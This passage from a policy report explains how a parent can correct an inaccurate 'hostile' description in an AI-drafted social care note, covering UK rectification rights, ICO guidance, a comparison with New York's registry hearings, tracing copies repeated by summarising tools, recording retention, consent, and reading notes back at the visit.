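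What Ms Hall should ask for depends on what she finds when she compares the note with the recording. The table gives four possibilities.

| What the recording shows | What she can ask for |
|---|---|
| Ms Hall's mother made the complaint, and the software put it under Ms Hall's name. | Correction of a factual error |
| Ms Hall complained about unreturned calls, and nothing else suggests hostility. | Her own words in place of the sentence |
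| She swore at the worker, who did think her hostile. | The worker's name, the date and the reason beside the opinion, with Ms Hall's account |
| A health visitor wrongly told the worker that Ms Hall had thrown out two nurses. | A note that the claim is false |

In the last case, the recording accurately captures a false statement. NHS England doesn't expect organisations to alter the recording, but if they keep it, they must mark the error so that nobody relies on it and no later summary repeats it.

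Article 16 of the UK GDPR gives people the right to have inaccurate information about them corrected, known as the right to rectification. Under the ICO's guidance, Ms Hall can make a valid request verbally to any employee, without naming the right or the article. Telling a social worker on the doorstep "That's not true, take it out" would count. Staff need training to recognise such a request, or they may record it as more hostility.

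It is still safer to write. People should state what is wrong, how to correct it and what evidence they have, according to the ICO's *Your right to get your data corrected*. Ms Hall's letter might read:

> The case note of 3 March describes me as hostile to professionals. This is misleading. The recording shows that I complained about having four social workers and about calls that nobody returned. Please replace the sentence with what I said, correct every document that repeats it, and tell me who has received it.

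The council has one month to answer, or up to three if the request is complex. The more serious the decisions that rest on the information, the more carefully the council must check it. The ICO recommends restricting use of the disputed information during the check. A child protection team can't stop using a whole file, but it can flag a disputed sentence and should do so before the conference meets.

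A record can sometimes be corrected without deleting the original text. The ICO gives the example of a misdiagnosis, which may stay in a patient's records because it explains the treatment she received, as long as the records also make the right diagnosis clear. A council may similarly need to keep the original sentence if someone based a decision on it. But the correction has to appear beside the sentence, because a worker who reads only the March note won't see a letter from Ms Hall filed 300 pages later.

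#### If the council refuses

If the council is satisfied that the sentence is accurate, it must give its reasons and tell Ms Hall that she can complain to the ICO or go to court. The ICO also recommends recording on the system that she disputes the sentence and why. Cumbria Police helps people write a statement of this kind, called a "disputed information marker", and attaches it to the disputed data. This is a good model for councils because many people would find it hard to write one alone.

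Ms Hall should complain to the council first and then to the ICO. Under a provision of the 2018 Act, reproduced by the legal publisher Better Regulation, if the ICO orders the council to correct inaccurate data, it may also order it to correct or erase any opinion that appears to be based on those data. Suppose the file wrongly records that Ms Hall refused three visits, and a manager called her hostile because of it. If she proves that the visits never happened, she could get the opinion removed as well. It may therefore be worth challenging the facts behind a description before challenging the description.

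She can also ask a court to enforce her rights, though the ICO strongly advises getting independent legal advice first. If the council has already started care proceedings, her lawyer can challenge the sentence there. In *Re A* (2015), Sir James Munby, then the most senior family judge in England and Wales, held that a council must prove the facts it relies on when a parent disputes them. He warned that a council may struggle to do this with only second-hand material from its files and no witness who saw what happened. Ms Hall's lawyer could ask the social worker what Ms Hall did that was hostile. But a win in the family court doesn't automatically change the council's file, so she would still need to ask for a correction.

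### Challenging a registry finding in New York

American states keep registers of people whom child protection agencies have found responsible for abuse or neglect. A listing can keep someone out of jobs with children. In New York, a parent has 90 days after notice of a finding to ask the state to amend it. If the state refuses, she gets a hearing, where the agency must prove the maltreatment by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it more likely happened than not.

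New York used to require only "some credible evidence" to keep someone on the register. In *Valmonte v. Bane* (1994), a federal appeals court found the state's safeguards inadequate. The case involved a mother listed for slapping her daughter, and the court noted that nearly three quarters of people who sought removal eventually succeeded. People with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal, so this doesn't mean that three quarters of all listings were wrong. The state adopted a higher standard for new cases starting in 2022.

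A New York parent gets a hearing where the agency has to prove its case, which Ms Hall doesn't get just by asking for a correction. But the hearing is about whether maltreatment took place. A sentence like "Mother is hostile to professionals" might influence the investigator without being the finding under appeal, whereas the British right to ask for a correction applies to any sentence about Ms Hall.

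### Correcting every copy

By May, the sentence from March may be in a chronology, an assessment and the conference report. If the council corrects only the original note, a drafting tool that later reads the file can repeat the description.

When the council corrects the sentence, it must tell everyone it has shared the sentence with, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If Ms Hall asks, it must also tell her who they are. For a conference report, the recipients might include her child's school, the health visitor and the police. The council must also keep its own copies accurate.

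Those copies are hard to find because summaries reword things. A search for "hostile" would miss "has a difficult relationship with services". The council needs a record of which documents each AI draft used, so it can trace the sentence forward from March and check every later document. It should then generate a new chronology from the corrected file and check whether the description reappears.

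A correction can itself mislead readers once a tool summarises it. For example, a tool might summarise "Ms Hall disputes that she is hostile" as "There have been disputes about Ms Hall's hostility". It is safer to put her actual words in the main text and keep the history of the dispute in a linked note that the tool doesn't summarise.

Changing the words in a record doesn't undo a decision that relied on them. If the conference approved a protection plan partly because of Ms Hall's supposed hostility, somebody should ask its members whether they would still approve the plan.

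### Keeping or deleting recordings

NHS England allows organisations to delete the recording and transcript once a professional has approved the summary, unless they need them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. It considers the right to rectification met if the organisation corrects the summary and then deletes the recording. That works when the professional catches the error, but Ms Hall's social worker missed the one in her case.

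Some people who spoke to Lacey thought fuller records and transcripts could help settle disputes about what someone said. Auditors also need recordings.

But a recording of a home visit may include a child describing abuse, details of a grandmother's illness and the voice of a visitor who didn't know that the device was on. Leaking it would expose far more than leaking a one-page note. Some people will also say less if they know that the council will keep the recording for years, and that could hide a danger to a child.

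A reasonable compromise would be to keep each recording until, say, 60 days after the person receives the approved note, and longer if they dispute it or a court case is under way. The period should start when they receive the note because they can't challenge a sentence they haven't seen. The council could also keep a small random sample for audits, with people's agreement and strict limits on access. It would have to explain this policy beforehand, and it couldn't use NHS England's suggested wording for staff, that the recording "will be deleted once I have checked that the notes are accurate", because that would be untrue.

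### Consent when someone needs the service

In Scotland, the SSSC tells workers to get consent when they use AI in someone's care. NHS England says that staff don't need explicit consent for individual care, but must tell people about the AI at the start and accept a refusal. Under both positions, Ms Hall should know about the tool and be able to say no.

The difference matters more for the council's legal justification. Consent is valid in data protection law only if the person gives it freely, and a mother who fears losing her child may not feel free to refuse a social worker. Lacey's contributors raised this more than any other subject, and asked when a council should rely on its legal duties instead of explicit consent. Relying on those duties, which NHS England calls "public task", seems more honest, as long as the council still offers a real choice about the recording.

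People have a real choice only if refusing does not count against them. NHS England suggests telling people how a refusal might affect their care, for instance by leaving less time to talk. In a child protection visit, that could sound like a threat, even if it is true. A council should also forbid staff to treat a refusal as evidence of poor engagement. Otherwise Ms Hall, whose file already describes her as "hostile", would risk making her record worse by refusing.

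Some people have particular reasons to object to AI recording. Oliver Bruff of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the CELCIS webinar about children who were uncomfortable with an AI recorder after bad experiences of recorded police interviews. Social workers in adult care said they wouldn't use the tools with people who have paranoia or schizophrenia, because recording could distress them. If someone lacks the mental capacity to decide, NHS England tells staff to check whether anyone has legal authority to decide for them and whether the person has objected to similar technology before. If neither is the case, staff must decide in the person's best interests.

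"I'm using a tool to take notes" leaves out most of what Ms Hall needs to know. A better explanation would take under a minute:

> This will record us, and software will write a summary. The summary can get things wrong, including what you're like as a person. I'll check it and send you a copy. We delete the recording 60 days after you get the copy, unless you tell us something is wrong. You can say no, or ask me to stop at any point, and it won't affect your case.

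### Reading the note back

Ms Hall might not have needed these procedures if the worker had shown her the draft in March. A drafting tool can produce a summary before the worker leaves the house, so the worker could read out the main descriptions and ask whether they are fair. Ms Hall would probably have objected to "hostile", and the worker could have written "frustrated at having had four social workers" instead. They could also write the summary together. If they still disagreed, the note could include each person's view under their name.

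The best evidence that this would catch errors comes from American medicine, where many patients can read their notes online. *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care Notes* (Bell et al., 2020) surveyed 22,889 patients who had read at least one note. About 21% reported an error, and 42% of those considered it serious. Another article titled *Words Matter* (Fernández et al., 2021) found that 10.5% of patients had felt judged or offended by something in their notes. Patients can be wrong about errors, and people who answer surveys may be unusually careful readers, but patients evidently notice both wrong facts and unfair descriptions.

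There is less evidence about staff and patients writing notes together. In *Impact of Person-Centered Planning and Collaborative Documentation on Treatment Adherence*, Stanhope and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned ten American mental health clinics either to train staff in shared care planning and shared note-writing or to carry on as usual. Patients at the clinics that trained staff became more likely to take their medication as prescribed. The trial tested both practices at once and didn't measure how accurate the notes were, so it can't show that shared writing prevents errors.

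No one appears to have published a trial of either practice with AI-drafted social care notes. A council could run one by choosing visits at random for a read-back, then having raters compare all the approved notes with the recordings. It would also need to measure how long the read-backs take, since they leave less time for the rest of the visit.

A worker can't safely read some notes aloud. If Ms Reed's attacker were in the next room, reading back her account of the assault could get her killed. A worker may also need to record a suspicion about a parent before telling the parent. People who depend on a service may agree to a description because they are afraid to argue, so agreement at the end of a visit shouldn't count as proof that the note is right, or stop Ms Hall from disputing hers in May.
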